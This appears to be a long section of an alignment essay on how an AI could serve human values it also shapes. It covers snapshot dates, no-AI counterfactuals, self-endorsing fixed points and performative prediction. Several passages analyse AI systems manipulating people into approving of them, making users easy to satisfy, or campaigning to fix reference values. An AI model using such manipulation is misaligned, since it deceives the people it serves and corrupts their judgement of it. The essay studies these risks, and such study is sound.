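In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano and colleagues replaced the isolated thinker with a chain of people living in possible futures. The report is mainly about getting an AI to say truthfully what it knows about things people can't check themselves, such as whether a person who appears on camera is really there. An appendix sketches how, if this worked, the AI's answers could define a goal.

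People today can evaluate what happens to them tomorrow but not the distant future, so the procedure begins with a person who looks at the futures the AI is considering and picks a favourite delegate. The delegate is usually a near-future version of the person choosing, but it can be someone else, such as someone likely to make wiser decisions. For example, the candidates might be the person's self tomorrow if the AI locks the door and their self tomorrow if it doesn't. If the first gets fed and the second misses a meal, the person will probably choose the first. That delegate chooses the next one in the same way, and the process continues for a long time. The AI then picks its present action by predicting how much the final delegate would like it.

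Christiano gave two main reasons for the change. An AI might be able to acquire power but unable to reason about the abstract computation in the 2012 definition. The hypothetical people in that computation would also be very unlike anyone in the real world, so they might reach bad conclusions. The new version relies on predictions about people living in the real world under an AI's protection. The AI doesn't have to foresee their eventual values in detail. It needs to keep them safe, acquire influence on their behalf, and let them use that influence once they have worked out what they want.

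A reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a discussion about Christiano's Alignment Research Center, describes the aim as giving people time, space and safety to work out what they want. People should decide when and how AI enters that process. Competition shouldn't force them to deploy a system and accept whatever it does to their values.

The new version loses some of the old one's protection. The first person in the chain is still the present one, but the later delegates live in futures that the AI affects. It might be much easier for an AI to make these people pleased with anything than to get them what they would have wanted. The report's remedy is to separate the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it, so that making the inhabitants easy to satisfy doesn't improve the score. The drawback is that the evaluator's preferences may differ from those of everyone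 living in that future.

Separating the two roles does not address every kind of influence. In one of the report's examples, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and spends a lot of time making them. Nothing looks wrong with the viewer's reflection. But the viewer had no strong preference beforehand among many possible advertisements, and almost all the versions of the viewer who watched a different one think the paperclip plan is bad. The AI could discount the odd conclusion by averaging over futures that looked equally good in advance, even if no one understood how the advertisement worked.

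Averages can mislead too. Suppose people stay sane only in air close to the usual mixture and slowly lose their minds in most others. An average over all possible atmospheres would then treat madness as the normal result of reflection. The report therefore departs from the average when there is evidence that a situation closely resembles the conditions people are adapted to. It does not give the same priority to whatever would happen by default, because sophisticated adversaries may be manipulating people by default.

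Small errors can also build up as each delegate chooses the next. According to the report, this risk is essentially inevitable, because people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow. Christiano raised a more specific problem with delegates who discover that the AI made a mistake in their past. If they say so, the AI may choose a different future in which they never exist, so they have a selfish reason to say they are happy with how things went.

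### What people would have come to value without the AI

A snapshot of a twenty-year-old's values leaves out whatever that person would have learned from raising children, falling ill or moving abroad. The idealisation procedure can supply facts and arguments, but people also form preferences by living a particular life, like Bykvist's philosopher who might have become a fiddler. In the no-AI counterfactual, people argue, make mistakes and change their minds at their usual pace. The AI starts from the values they would have reached, so designers don't have to reproduce that experience inside the idealisation procedure.

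How much growth this adds depends on how long the counterfactual runs. At zero years it is a snapshot. If the constituency is people alive today, the counterfactual can't run beyond their lifetimes, so it allows for growing up and growing old but not for moral changes that take several generations. Running it longer would mean counting their descendants' values, which would change whose values the AI serves.

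Running the counterfactual for a long time also raises Arbital's objection that people might ruin their own minds without AI. If they accidentally left everyone in a permanent state of bliss, the AI would have to start from the values of people content with anything. Idealisation might not fix this, because someone whose brain produces contentment whatever happens may still be content after learning all the facts.

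A designer could stop the counterfactual after ten years, before such an accident was likely. But to choose ten years over fifty, the designer would have to judge which changes are growth and which are damage. The counterfactual was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that judgement. A designer who can make that judgement reliably could apply it directly to changes in the real world.

History without the AI could also have gone more than one way. Yudkowsky uses "spread" to describe cases where the result of extrapolation is unpredictable, either because of chance or because nobody can do the calculation. If a close election would have sent a country's values in one of two directions, the no-AI counterfactual gives two sets of reference values, each with a probability. Yudkowsky advises that in such cases the AI should leave options open and wait for humankind to decide. But people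 would decide in a world where the AI already exists, so to that extent even his proposal departs from a pure snapshot.

### What would have happened instead

The phrase "had the AI not acted" is less clear when there is more than one AI. Suppose that if Alice's assistant had not existed, she would have bought a rival company's assistant, which soothes its users, and would have come to put ease before health. The no-AI counterfactual therefore takes "ease before health" as her reference values, and under those values her assistant should soothe her, by 8 to 3. A rival product that Alice never used has determined what her own assistant should do.

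When two AIs both follow this rule, each starts from the values people would have if only the other were running. Neither can shift its own target, as the theory of uninfluenceable learning requires, but each target may still be the product of the other AI's manipulation.

Designers could respond by imagining a world with no advanced AI. This removes the rival but requires a much larger change to history. Companies, schools and newspapers would have lacked systems they now use, and nobody can observe what they would have done instead. The designers would also have to decide which systems count as AI. If they removed chatbots but kept the software that ranks posts and videos, people in the counterfactual would still grow up under considerable automated influence.

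At the other extreme, designers could ask what people would value if the AI paused for the next minute. That is much easier to estimate, and the AI could still protect people from outside manipulation without first having to imagine years without its help. But values hardly change in a minute, so the reference values would be close to the ones people hold now, including every change the AI had already made. If the AI repeated the comparison each minute, it could greatly change people's values over time, because each comparison would start from values it had already changed. To prevent this, designers would have to start the comparison from a fixed date in the past.

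### Choosing a date

Large numbers of people have talked to chatbots since late 2022, and automated systems were choosing much of what people read and watched online for years before that. A snapshot of people's values taken today would therefore include whatever influence these systems have had. A snapshot from any date before a new AI existed would still stop that AI from choosing its own standard, because the AI can't change the past. But a recent snapshot probably won't work if the purpose is to find values that no AI has influenced.

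An earlier date has its own problems. A snapshot from 2005 would represent many of today's adults as small children, leave out people born later, and rely on poor records. Yudkowsky allows extrapolation to start from an approximate model of a mind when no complete readout of the brain exists, but an approximation built from old letters and photographs would involve a lot of guesswork. Under Christiano's definition, a thin record would fit many different models of the person, and the simplest might not resemble the person much. Even a perfect record from 2005 would show people whom parents, schools, advertisers and governments had deliberately influenced.

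A future date creates a different problem, because anyone who knows it can prepare for it. Suppose an AI will take its reference values from a snapshot on 1 January 2030. A group that wins people over in December 2029 would gain influence for as long as the AI serves those values, while an election victory usually lasts a few years. Governments, religious movements and companies would have a reason to campaign as hard as they could. AI systems already in use could also campaign, either on their own or at their owners' direction. A good idealisation procedure would discount a passing panic, but it might not discount a sincere conversion brought about by such a campaign.

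A scheme that starts from a single person concentrates this pressure on that person. Under QACI, anyone who influences the person shortly before they write the recorded answer may influence everything the AI later does. The same is true of the person whom the 2012 definition models as H.

If the AI uses people's values from a past date, nobody can campaign to change those values, but somebody still has to choose the date. Attitudes to same-sex marriage changed greatly in many countries between 1990 and 2020. Someone who expects part of that difference to survive idealisation can favour one side by arguing for an early or a late snapshot. Arbital's point that people find it easier to agree on a procedure before they know its results suggests a partial remedy. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron may still agree to give an AI the same rules of evidence, especially if it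 hasn't yet given an answer. People could similarly agree on a range of past dates and pick one at random, which would make it harder to choose a date for its expected result. The lottery would be fair to supporters of different dates, but it would give no reason to think people's values were better on the chosen date.

### The ancient Greeks

A snapshot can also preserve the mistakes of its time, as in the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Suppose the Greeks had been clever enough to notice that people sometimes change their minds. They still couldn't just tell the machine to do what is right, because it would need that goal stated as a question it could compute. Arbital suggests that the machine should instead extrapolate from the Greeks as they were, and that their values should improve through the extrapolation.

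On this view, the snapshot's date fixes only where the reasoning starts. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to run far enough to discover which of today's normal practices would later horrify people, as slavery does now. His candidates include sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. If people would "predictably scream later, the rules change now". A snapshot from Athens in 400 BC would record widespread acceptance of slavery, but E(w₀) would include that acceptance only if the people in the snapshot would still accept slavery after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and understanding their own motives. Some of their support rested on beliefs that more knowledge could have undermined, such as the belief that some people are slaves by nature.

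This reply shows that a snapshot doesn't have to preserve the opinions of its date, but not that the extrapolation would correct every serious mistake. People gave up slavery partly because of revolts, political campaigns and economic change, and nobody knows how far learning and reflection could replace these. Yudkowsky's phrase "grown up farther together" helps somewhat, since it implies that the extrapolation should model people influencing one another rather than one person thinking alone.

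The discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* raised a related worry about human brains as they are today. One reader asked what happens when people later modify themselves so much that H no longer resembles them. The answer was that H could simulate such minds during the deliberation. The reader replied that the real AI mostly reasons about these simulations without running them, so U would become increasingly out of date. The definition of U stays the same, and it allows H to take the new minds into account. But the AI's estimate of U may become less reliable as people become less like anyone in its evidence.

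The idealisation procedure can reflect the assumptions of its time. Greek designers might have assumed that a better version of a person would be braver in battle and built that into E. More extrapolation would then have strengthened the mistake. Yudkowsky tries to limit the damage by making the first procedure temporary. It only has to work well enough to determine which procedure people would want, and can then rewrite or replace itself. He acknowledges that the programmers still choose the starting point, and that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different final procedures.

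The no-AI counterfactual also looks better in the Greek example than it did when applied to people alive today. If the Greeks' machine had predicted what people would come to value over the next 2,400 years without it, the prediction would have included today's values. A reader who prefers these to Athenian values may count that in the counterfactual's favour. But this test assumes that history led to improvement, and it counts the values of many later generations, which a constituency limited to Greeks alive at the time would exclude.

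Whichever starting point the designers choose, they must also decide whether to look at the result before the AI acts on it. Arbital imagines the ancient Greeks running the extrapolation, discovering a future without glorious deaths in battle, and being horrified. They would be tempted to override the result and restore their original values. Refusing to look would avoid that temptation, but they might then miss a fault that turned their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests letting one person see the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop", with no other information reaching the programmers if the answer is "stop". But an ancient Athenian in that role might have answered "stop" because the result had moved beyond Athenian values.

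## The case for values that endorse the policy that shaped them, and whether such values exist

It is hard to say why the values of one date should outrank those of another, and a no-AI counterfactual raises the same question about an imagined history. The second answer to the circularity gives up the search for a privileged starting point. People will have to live with whatever the AI does, so the AI could look for a policy that is best by the idealised values those people will then hold. In the notation introduced for Alice, it looks for values v that satisfy

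v = F(v)

and carries out B(v), which is then a self-endorsing policy. The AI has helped to form the people who judge it, but their considered judgement is that it did the right thing.

### Approval from the people who live with the result

Suppose an AI follows a snapshot of its constituency's values for fifty years, during which everyone changes their mind about how to raise children and would keep the new view after full reflection. Unless the old values included deference to later ones, the AI keeps overruling everyone based on opinions none of them still holds. A self-endorsing policy can't lead to this, because it is best by the values people have reached.

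An AI's influence on those values may not count against them. Everyone's values come partly from parents, teachers and the place where they grew up, so if outside influence disqualified values, nobody would have any left for an AI to serve. A woman who loves Portuguese poetry because she grew up in Lisbon would have loved something else if she had grown up in Seoul, and she doesn't think less of the poetry for that.

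The view also has the technical advantage of not requiring comparisons of scores across rows. Doubling the scores in one row of Alice's table changed the choice of an assistant that made such comparisons. It can't change whether soothing is self-endorsing, because that check compares soothing with encouraging using only the values that soothing produces.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, discusses a similar test for nudges, which steer people's choices without taking any option away. He and the economist Richard Thaler had proposed that a nudge meant for people's own good should make them better off "as judged by themselves". People would often give the same verdict before and after the nudge. Luke, for example, who has heart disease and forgets his medicine, wanted to take it all along and is glad of his doctor's reminders. Jonathan, however,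 liked talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings were a nuisance by his earlier preferences, but most people would say they did him good, and he would now agree.

Sunstein's harder cases involve people with no settled preference beforehand. Mary would prefer whichever health plan she was given by default, whether it was a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with generous cover. Thomas is unsure about an operation and will follow his doctor's advice, whatever it is. Sunstein accepts that the test gives no single answer in these cases, although it still excludes any plan that Mary would dislike once she had it.

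*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) extends this to transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change a person's life so much that they may be a very different person when they judge the choice afterwards. People might be happy with their choice either way, so their own judgement doesn't show which choice was better. An AI that reorganised work, education and family life could put a whole constituency in this position at once.

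### When no policy endorses itself

Mary has two plans that are endorsed by the values they produce, but in some cases no such plan exists. In Yudkowsky's banana example, a person who gets a banana doesn't want it, and a person who doesn't get one complains. Giving the banana and withholding it are therefore each wrong by the values they produce.

A lottery may produce values that endorse the policy that shaped them. Let p be the probability that the AI gives the person a banana, and suppose the person's net desire for one is 1 − 2p. The desire then falls from 1 if the AI never gives bananas to −1 if it always does. Any positive desire makes "always" the best policy, and any negative desire makes "never" the best. At p = ½ the desire is zero, so every lottery is equally good, including the even one. The values that the even lottery produces therefore endorse it, but only in the weak sense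 that the person is indifferent and has no objection to it.

The lottery works only if desire depends on the odds, but complaints usually depend on the outcome. Suppose the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to give a person a banana, and the person wants the banana if they lose the toss but not if they win. If they get the banana, the best policy by their values is never to give it. If they don't, the best policy is always to give it. No probability p of giving the banana is best in both cases, so the lottery only makes it random which of the two complaints the person will have.

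Social scientists faced this circularity when they asked whether anyone could publish a correct forecast of an event that the forecast affects. Suppose some voters rally to whichever candidate seems to be losing, so that when a pollster forecasts a share x for one candidate, that candidate receives 0.8 − 0.5x. A forecast of 60% produces a result of 50%. If the pollster corrects the forecast to 50%, the result is 55%, and a forecast of 55% produces 52.5%. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani recall that this endless correction originally led people to think that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences.

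A published forecast can still come true under fairly general conditions. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections from the same year, used a fixed-point theorem to show that some forecast will come true after publication if the public's reaction to forecasts is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. In the example, that forecast is 53⅓%, since 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.533 = 0.533. An answer existed even though one way of looking for it led to endless correction.

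Later results are mixed. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a model of markets under uncertainty and found that a correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction rests on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, from 2025, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence the data. Its proof uses a statistical definition of accuracy, under which predictions are good enough if a chosen set of tests can't distinguish the predicted outcomes from the real ones. This doesn't solve the problem in the banana example, because an AI can predict the person's complaint perfectly and still have no policy that prevents it.

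### What guarantees a solution

The mathematics is easiest to see when a single number describes the values, such as the weight v, from 0 to 1, that people's idealised values give to health relative to ease. If we plot F(v) against v and add the diagonal line where v = F(v), the curve starts on or above the diagonal, because F(0) can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, because F(1) can't be above 1. If the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. In the banana example, the curve jumps from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it.

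Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Simon used, extends this to values that take many numbers to describe. It guarantees at least one fixed point under four conditions:

- A finite list of numbers describes each candidate set of values, and each number stays within fixed limits, with the limits themselves included.
- Any blend of two candidates is also a candidate.
- F always leads from one candidate to another, never to something outside the range.
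- A small change in v makes only a small change in F(v).

Kakutani's theorem covers cases where several policies are equally good, so that F(v) is a set of possible results. This set must not be empty and must include every blend of its members. A continuity condition also requires that if a sequence of candidates approaches a limit and their results approach a limit, the limit of the results is among the possible results for the limit of the candidates. The even lottery meets these conditions. At p = ½, everything from "never" to "always" is equally good, and this range fills the gap that the curve would otherwise jump across.

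Continuity is perhaps the least likely of these conditions to hold for human values. A chance meeting can start a religious conversion, and Christiano's ten-second paperclip advertisement was supposed to decide what its viewer would care about five years later. The AI's choice can also change abruptly. If people's values are nearly balanced between building a dam and keeping the valley, a tiny shift in them reverses the best policy. People who grow up beside a reservoir may then form different values from those who grow up beside a wild river.

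It is also doubtful that values can always be blended. Weights on health and ease can fall between two extremes, but there may be no coherent set of values halfway between those of a devout Catholic and a convinced atheist. An agnostic's values are not a mix of the two. Lotteries can blend policies, but as the banana example shows, they help only if people's values respond to the odds.

The limits may not exist either. Suppose whenever people achieve an ambition of size v, they come to want v + 1. Then F(v) = v + 1, which never equals v. Yudkowsky hopes humankind will keep growing morally for a very long time, and if that growth has no end, there may be no final set of values for a policy to match.

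These doubts mean that a solution isn't guaranteed, but one may still exist. In Alice's table, each policy leads to values that endorse it, even though neither theorem applies because the table has only two policies and no blends between them. Where the theorems do apply, they don't show how many solutions there are or whether any of them is good.

### A single solution

The view is strongest when there is exactly one fixed point and people reach it from any starting point. Suppose that if the AI serves people as though they give health a weight of v, they would on reflection give it a weight of F(v) = 0.3 + 0.5v. If the AI assumes they care only about ease (v = 0), they would still give health a weight of 0.3. If it assumes they care only about health (v = 1), they would give it 0.8. The only fixed point is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

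An AI that updates its target each time people's values settle will approach 0.6, halving the remaining distance each round. Starting from 0, the successive values are 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625. Starting from 1, they are 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.625.

F is a contraction, a map that shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor. That is, |F(u) − F(v)| ≤ k|u − v| for every u and v, where k is a constant below 1. Here k is 0.5. A contraction can't have two fixed points, because it would leave both in place and the distance between them wouldn't shrink. On a closed range such as 0 to 1, applying the map repeatedly always leads to the one fixed point.

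There is a single solution if the differences in people's idealised values are always smaller, by some fixed factor, than the differences in the targets that led to them, so idealisation does not have to erase every difference the AI makes. But the AI still influences what the solution is. Suppose a more persuasive AI changes people so that F(v) = 0.3 + 0.6v. The only fixed point is then 0.75. People would end up giving more weight to health because the AI was better at changing them, and they would endorse the result just as fully.

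The most developed theory of such loops comes from machine learning. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. For example, if a bank's model rates a customer as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers often respond to changes in the data by retraining the model, which changes the data again. They call a model performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces. Such a model is a fixed point because retraining it on that data returns the same model.

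Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. A high γ means that the error rises sharply as the model moves away from its best setting, and a high β means that small changes in the data or the model can greatly change the slope of the error. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which corresponds to k. In an AI that serves people's values, ε would correspond to how strongly policies affect values, and β/γ to how strongly the best policy responds to a change in values. The loop settles down if their product is below 1.

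Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. One of the paper's counterexamples has a single stable point at 0, but retraining from anywhere else ends up swinging between 1 and −1 forever. The banana lottery behaves the same way. If the AI begins with p = 0.4, the person wants a banana, so the AI switches to "always". The person then stops wanting one, and the AI switches to "never". The even lottery produces values that endorse it, but an AI that keeps responding to the person's current desire doesn't find it.

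*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that even when every condition holds, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, so developers stop when the updates become small. Each round takes much longer with people than with a credit model. If values took ten years to settle after each change of policy, moving from 0 to within 0.01 of the solution at 0.6 would take six rounds, or sixty years. An AI that could predict F accurately could calculate the fixed point in advance and spare people the intermediate stages, but its case for the policy would then depend entirely on a forecast of what people would come to think.

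### A stable policy may not be the best one

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable model from the performatively optimal one, which has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it would produce. Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose that when a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25, so it predicts 75%, and the coin comes up heads 75% of the time. By the paper's formulas, the optimal model has θ = ⅓, so it predicts about 83%, but the coin comes up heads about 77% of the time.

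The optimal model is inaccurate, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because its higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The same incentive leads an assistant to make Alice easy to satisfy. Looking for a stable model removes this incentive, because the search compares models on one set of data at a time, so making the data easier to predict doesn't improve a model's score.

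Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023) discusses a similar distinction for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions but can influence the world through its answers. A prediction is a fixed point if it still matches what the AI believes after making it. As the title indicates, training can lead to such predictions if it uses a "stop gradient", which leaves a chosen effect out of the calculation of how to improve.

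Stable and optimal points lie close together when people or data respond only weakly to the AI. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the error reacts to changes in the data. But this bound allows a large gap if L is large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst point of all, by an arbitrarily large margin, even when ε is below γ/β and retraining converges.

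In an invented case with the same structure, an AI chooses the size θ of a concert programme, from 0 to 1. Hearing music gives people a taste for it, so their taste becomes 0.75θ. The programme is worth its size times people's taste, minus a cost of θ²/2, so the best size equals the taste. A full programme produces a taste of 0.75, so the AI cuts the programme to 0.75. Taste then falls to about 0.56, and the AI cuts the programme again. The cuts continue towards no concerts and no taste for them, the only outcome in which people's taste endorses the programme that shaped it.

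Each cut was the best choice by the taste people had at the time. But judged by the taste each programme created, the full programme was worth 0.25, the programme left after the first cut was worth 0.14, and the value eventually fell to zero. Whether this is a loss depends on whether worth can be compared across different tastes. Prediction errors share a common scale, so *Outside the Echo Chamber* can call its stable point the worst without qualification. But people who never hear music may not miss it. If the comparison makes no sense, nobody can say whether the society without music is better or worse.

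### Several solutions

Even a smooth F can have many solutions. Let F(v) = v²(3 − 2v) for v between 0 and 1, where v is still the weight on health. The fixed points are 0, where people care only about ease; ½, where they care about ease and health equally; and 1, where they care only about health. Applying F repeatedly moves values that start below ½ toward 0 and values that start above ½ toward 1.

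| Round | Starting from 0.4 | Starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Near ½, each round multiplies small differences by about 1.5, so the balanced solution is unstable. People at exactly ½ stay there, while people at 0.49 and 0.51 drift to opposite ends. Near 0 and 1, the map shrinks differences, so people return after a small disturbance.

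The choice of a starting date therefore matters again, although the view was attractive because it seemed to need no privileged starting point. If a constituency's weight on health was 0.4 in 2005 and 0.6 in 2025, an AI that starts from the earlier figure ends with people devoted to ease, and one that starts from the later figure ends with people devoted to health. A small manipulation could also determine the outcome. If an AI moved people from 0.4 to just above 0.5, following F from then on would produce the rest of the change.

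An AI could instead calculate all three solutions without choosing a starting point, but it would then need a rule for choosing among them. Instability alone is a weak reason to rule out the balanced solution. It means that a way of life needs more care to maintain, and many things people value, such as trust between strangers, are easier to destroy than to restore.

### Can people's own preferences rank the solutions?

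The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, looked for a ranking based only on people's own changing preferences. He compares an economy that shapes preferences to a table that alters the length of the rod measuring it. The rod might still be useful if one knew how its length changed. He proposes that people's preferences tend to move towards whatever they have, which he calls "preference conservatism".

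More exactly, preferences are adaptive if, for any two situations x and y, people who prefer y when they are used to x still prefer y once they are used to y. Someone with adaptive preferences who lives in Berlin and would prefer Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Von Weizsäcker then considers sequences of changes in which people judge each change by the preferences they formed after the previous one, and see it as an improvement. He asks whether such improvements can lead back to where they began.

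They can if there are only a few options, even with adaptive preferences. In his example there are three.

| What people are used to | Their ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

Suppose people used to A want B, people used to B want C, and people used to C want A. Suppose also that they are glad of each change once it has happened. An AI that followed their wishes would lead them in a circle, with their approval before and after every step. But people in each situation would prefer a different one, so none of the three is best by the values of the people living in it. Being glad of the last change is therefore a much weaker condition than living under a policy that is best by one's own values.

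Von Weizsäcker proves that adaptive preferences rule out such circles under three further conditions: preferences are continuous, people prefer more of every good to less, and a regularity condition holds. The main part of the regularity condition is that when two sets of preferences differ, their indifference curves (which connect bundles of goods ranked as equally good) through any given bundle meet only at that bundle. He also proves a converse in the same paper: if improvements never go in circles, and people's long-run choices on a given budget don't depend on their initial preferences, then their preferences are adaptive. His article *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) restates both results.

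Von Weizsäcker shows that, under his assumptions, if no series of improvements leads back to its starting point, there is a single scale V that ranks y above x whenever people can get from x to y by a series of improvements. Suppose people accustomed to A prefer A to B, and people accustomed to B prefer B to A, so neither group would want to switch directly. There may still be a path of small steps from A to B, each welcomed by the people who take it, and no such path back. In this sense B would be better than A, whichever preferences people currently held. This might settle some choices between self-endorsing policies.

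The result may not carry over well to extrapolated volition. In the central theorems, people's preferences concern bundles of goods and depend only on their own past consumption. A chapter of von Weizsäcker's 2024 book deals with imitation and advertising, which are closer to what an AI might do. The result also requires that people always prefer more of everything, which fits bread and housing better than honesty or religious faith. Von Weizsäcker's main evidence that preferences are adaptive in general is that Western societies have kept changing without stagnating, but many other things could explain that. He also accepts that where people end up may depend on their initial preferences, in which case they may well settle somewhere better than the nearby alternatives but worse than a distant one.

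He argues that if preferences are adaptive, people who want a public project beforehand will also approve of it later, unless they are wrong about its effects. But people may also reject a project now and approve of it once it has changed them, and he thinks innovators such as Steve Jobs succeeded by anticipating such changes. Approval beforehand is therefore the stricter test, and the later test adds only policies that people would now refuse. These include policies like Jonathan's warnings as well as policies like Alice's soothing.

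### Successful manipulation also passes

The main objection is that v = F(v) does not distinguish education from successful manipulation. An AI that deceives people clumsily may fail the test because they find out and resent it, but one that makes them sincerely and lastingly glad of what it did will pass. Sunstein himself raises this worry, citing the end of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the broken hero comes to love Big Brother. The more completely a policy changes the people who judge it, the more certain they are to approve of it, so their approval is weakest as evidence where the AI has the most power.

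Idealisation gives some protection against an AI manipulating people into approving of it. The values E(w(a)) are what people would want after learning the facts, including how the AI treated them, so approval that rests on a lie should disappear. But a change of character may survive full information. Someone whom years of soothing have made easygoing can learn exactly how it happened and feel grateful, and the test then counts that gratitude in favour of the policy that produced it.

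*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes a more general weakness in procedures that stop when they meet their own criterion. For example, a person working towards a consistent morality stops when it is perfectly consistent. According to the post, errors in setting up such a process are likely to make it converge falsely. The person could reach consistency by dropping every concern that was hard to reconcile with the others, and the process would stop just as it would after real moral progress. An AI looking for self-endorsing values might likewise find simple and shallow ones, because it is easy to keep people with few concerns in agreement with a policy.

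The objection refutes the claim that a policy is right because it endorses itself, but it doesn't show that self-endorsement is worthless. Sunstein defends his own test as a way to narrow the options without choosing among them. If an employer rearranges a cafeteria to put salad in front and the staff dislike the salad, the change fails the test. Similarly, if everyone who lived under an AI's policy would, on reflection, want a different one, that would count heavily against the policy. Self-endorsement is at most a necessary condition, and the banana example shows that it can be impossible to meet.

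A test that can refer to either earlier or later judgement also makes it easy to cheat by choosing whichever suits the case. The economist Robert Sugden (2017) argues in *Better off, as judged by themselves* that Sunstein and Thaler's book *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of their criterion and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to one. According to Sunstein, the first covers people who know they have trouble with self-control, and the second relies on preferences supposedly hidden beneath people's mistakes. An AI developer could do something similar by citing users' earlier wishes when those favour the product and their later gratitude when the earlier wishes don't.

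### Choosing among the solutions

One reply is to use welfare as a further standard for choosing between self-endorsing policies. For people like Mary and Thomas, Sunstein thinks at least some direct comparison of welfare is unavoidable, perhaps helped by evidence of what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. Paul and Sunstein think welfare might also settle transformative choices, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Studying active choices is workable for health insurance because researchers can find people whom no default has steered, but an AI that influences a whole society may leave no such people to study.

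It also matters whose idea of welfare the AI uses. If welfare means feeling satisfied, then soothing people counts as a good policy. A more demanding definition has to come from someone's values, whether those of the designers, of present people or of the people the policy produces. Some economists propose ranking preferences by people's higher-order preferences about which preferences to have. Von Weizsäcker objects that this assumes the higher-order preferences are fixed, which brings back the fixed standard that the theory of changing preferences was meant to avoid.

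Designers could combine the two approaches. The AI would consider only self-endorsing policies, those that are best by the values they produce, and choose among them using a snapshot of people's present values. In Alice's case it would choose encouragement, which is best both by her values on the day of her request and by the values it produces. This protects people from policies they would dread now or regret later. However, choosing a date for the snapshot still raises all the same problems, and the method fails when every self-endorsing policy looks terrible to people today.

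Yudkowsky is more relaxed about having several answers. If different starting definitions of volition lead to different "self-consistent attractors", each best by its own criterion, an AI could survey them to see whether one obviously stands out. If none does, he accepts that ("okay. Whatever") as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. He adds that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window may also have an enormous effect on the future. His remark about definitions of volition applies equally well to values and policies.

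People can often agree on a threshold when they can't agree on a ranking. They might disagree about whether a society of scholars is better than a society of athletes and still agree that both are better than a society of contented addicts. But they would be drawing that line with their present values, and the addicts would call their own society satisfactory. The comparison with the bird is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI that can predict where each attractor leads is making a choice, while the bird has no idea what its song will do.

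Yudkowsky's other suggestion is that where there are multiple attractors, the AI should keep the satisfactory avenues open and "not try to decide itself". Yudkowsky's essay also proposes that the AI should need much less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. It could then close off the paths that people would predictably be horrified to have taken and let them choose among the rest.

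Keeping options open seems the most attractive of the replies, because it gives the AI the least control over where people end up. But it is still a policy that affects the people who live under it. In the example with three fixed points, the AI would have to keep people near ½, where a drift from 0.50 to 0.51 grows to about 0.55 within four rounds. People might reasonably see its repeated corrections as interference with a decision they were still making. Some options also close while everyone waits. If a language has twenty elderly speakers left and the AI waits twenty years for others to decide whether to learn it, there will be nobody left to teach them.

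## The case for judging how values change instead of fixing where they start

Even an AI that waits for people to decide influences their values, and people welcome some influence, such as good teaching. The third answer to the circularity accepts such influence and sets standards for how values may change. An AI may change what people want if the change meets these standards, in which case it counts as legitimate value change.

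### Representatives who shape what voters want

Elected politicians are supposed to do what voters want, but their speeches and laws affect what voters want. Political theorists have therefore had to deal with a similar circular problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes several ways of answering to voters that the political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguished. In "promissory" representation, politicians answer for the promises they made at the last election. In "anticipatory" representation, they do what they think voters will reward at the next one. Suppose a city councillor votes for a charge on driving into the centre. Most of her voters oppose it, but she expects them to like the quieter streets by the next election. If she is right, she has answered to her voters by serving a preference they formed after she acted.

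The councillor also has several years to influence what voters will reward. She could explain the evidence on traffic or spread false stories about the charge's opponents, and either might win her the election. Nobody could tell from the vote count which she had done, so Mansbridge judges this kind of representation by the quality of deliberation across the political system. In later work, Mansbridge describes a form of accountability in which politicians and voters question each other to find out whether they still agree and whether their reasons for agreeing have changed.

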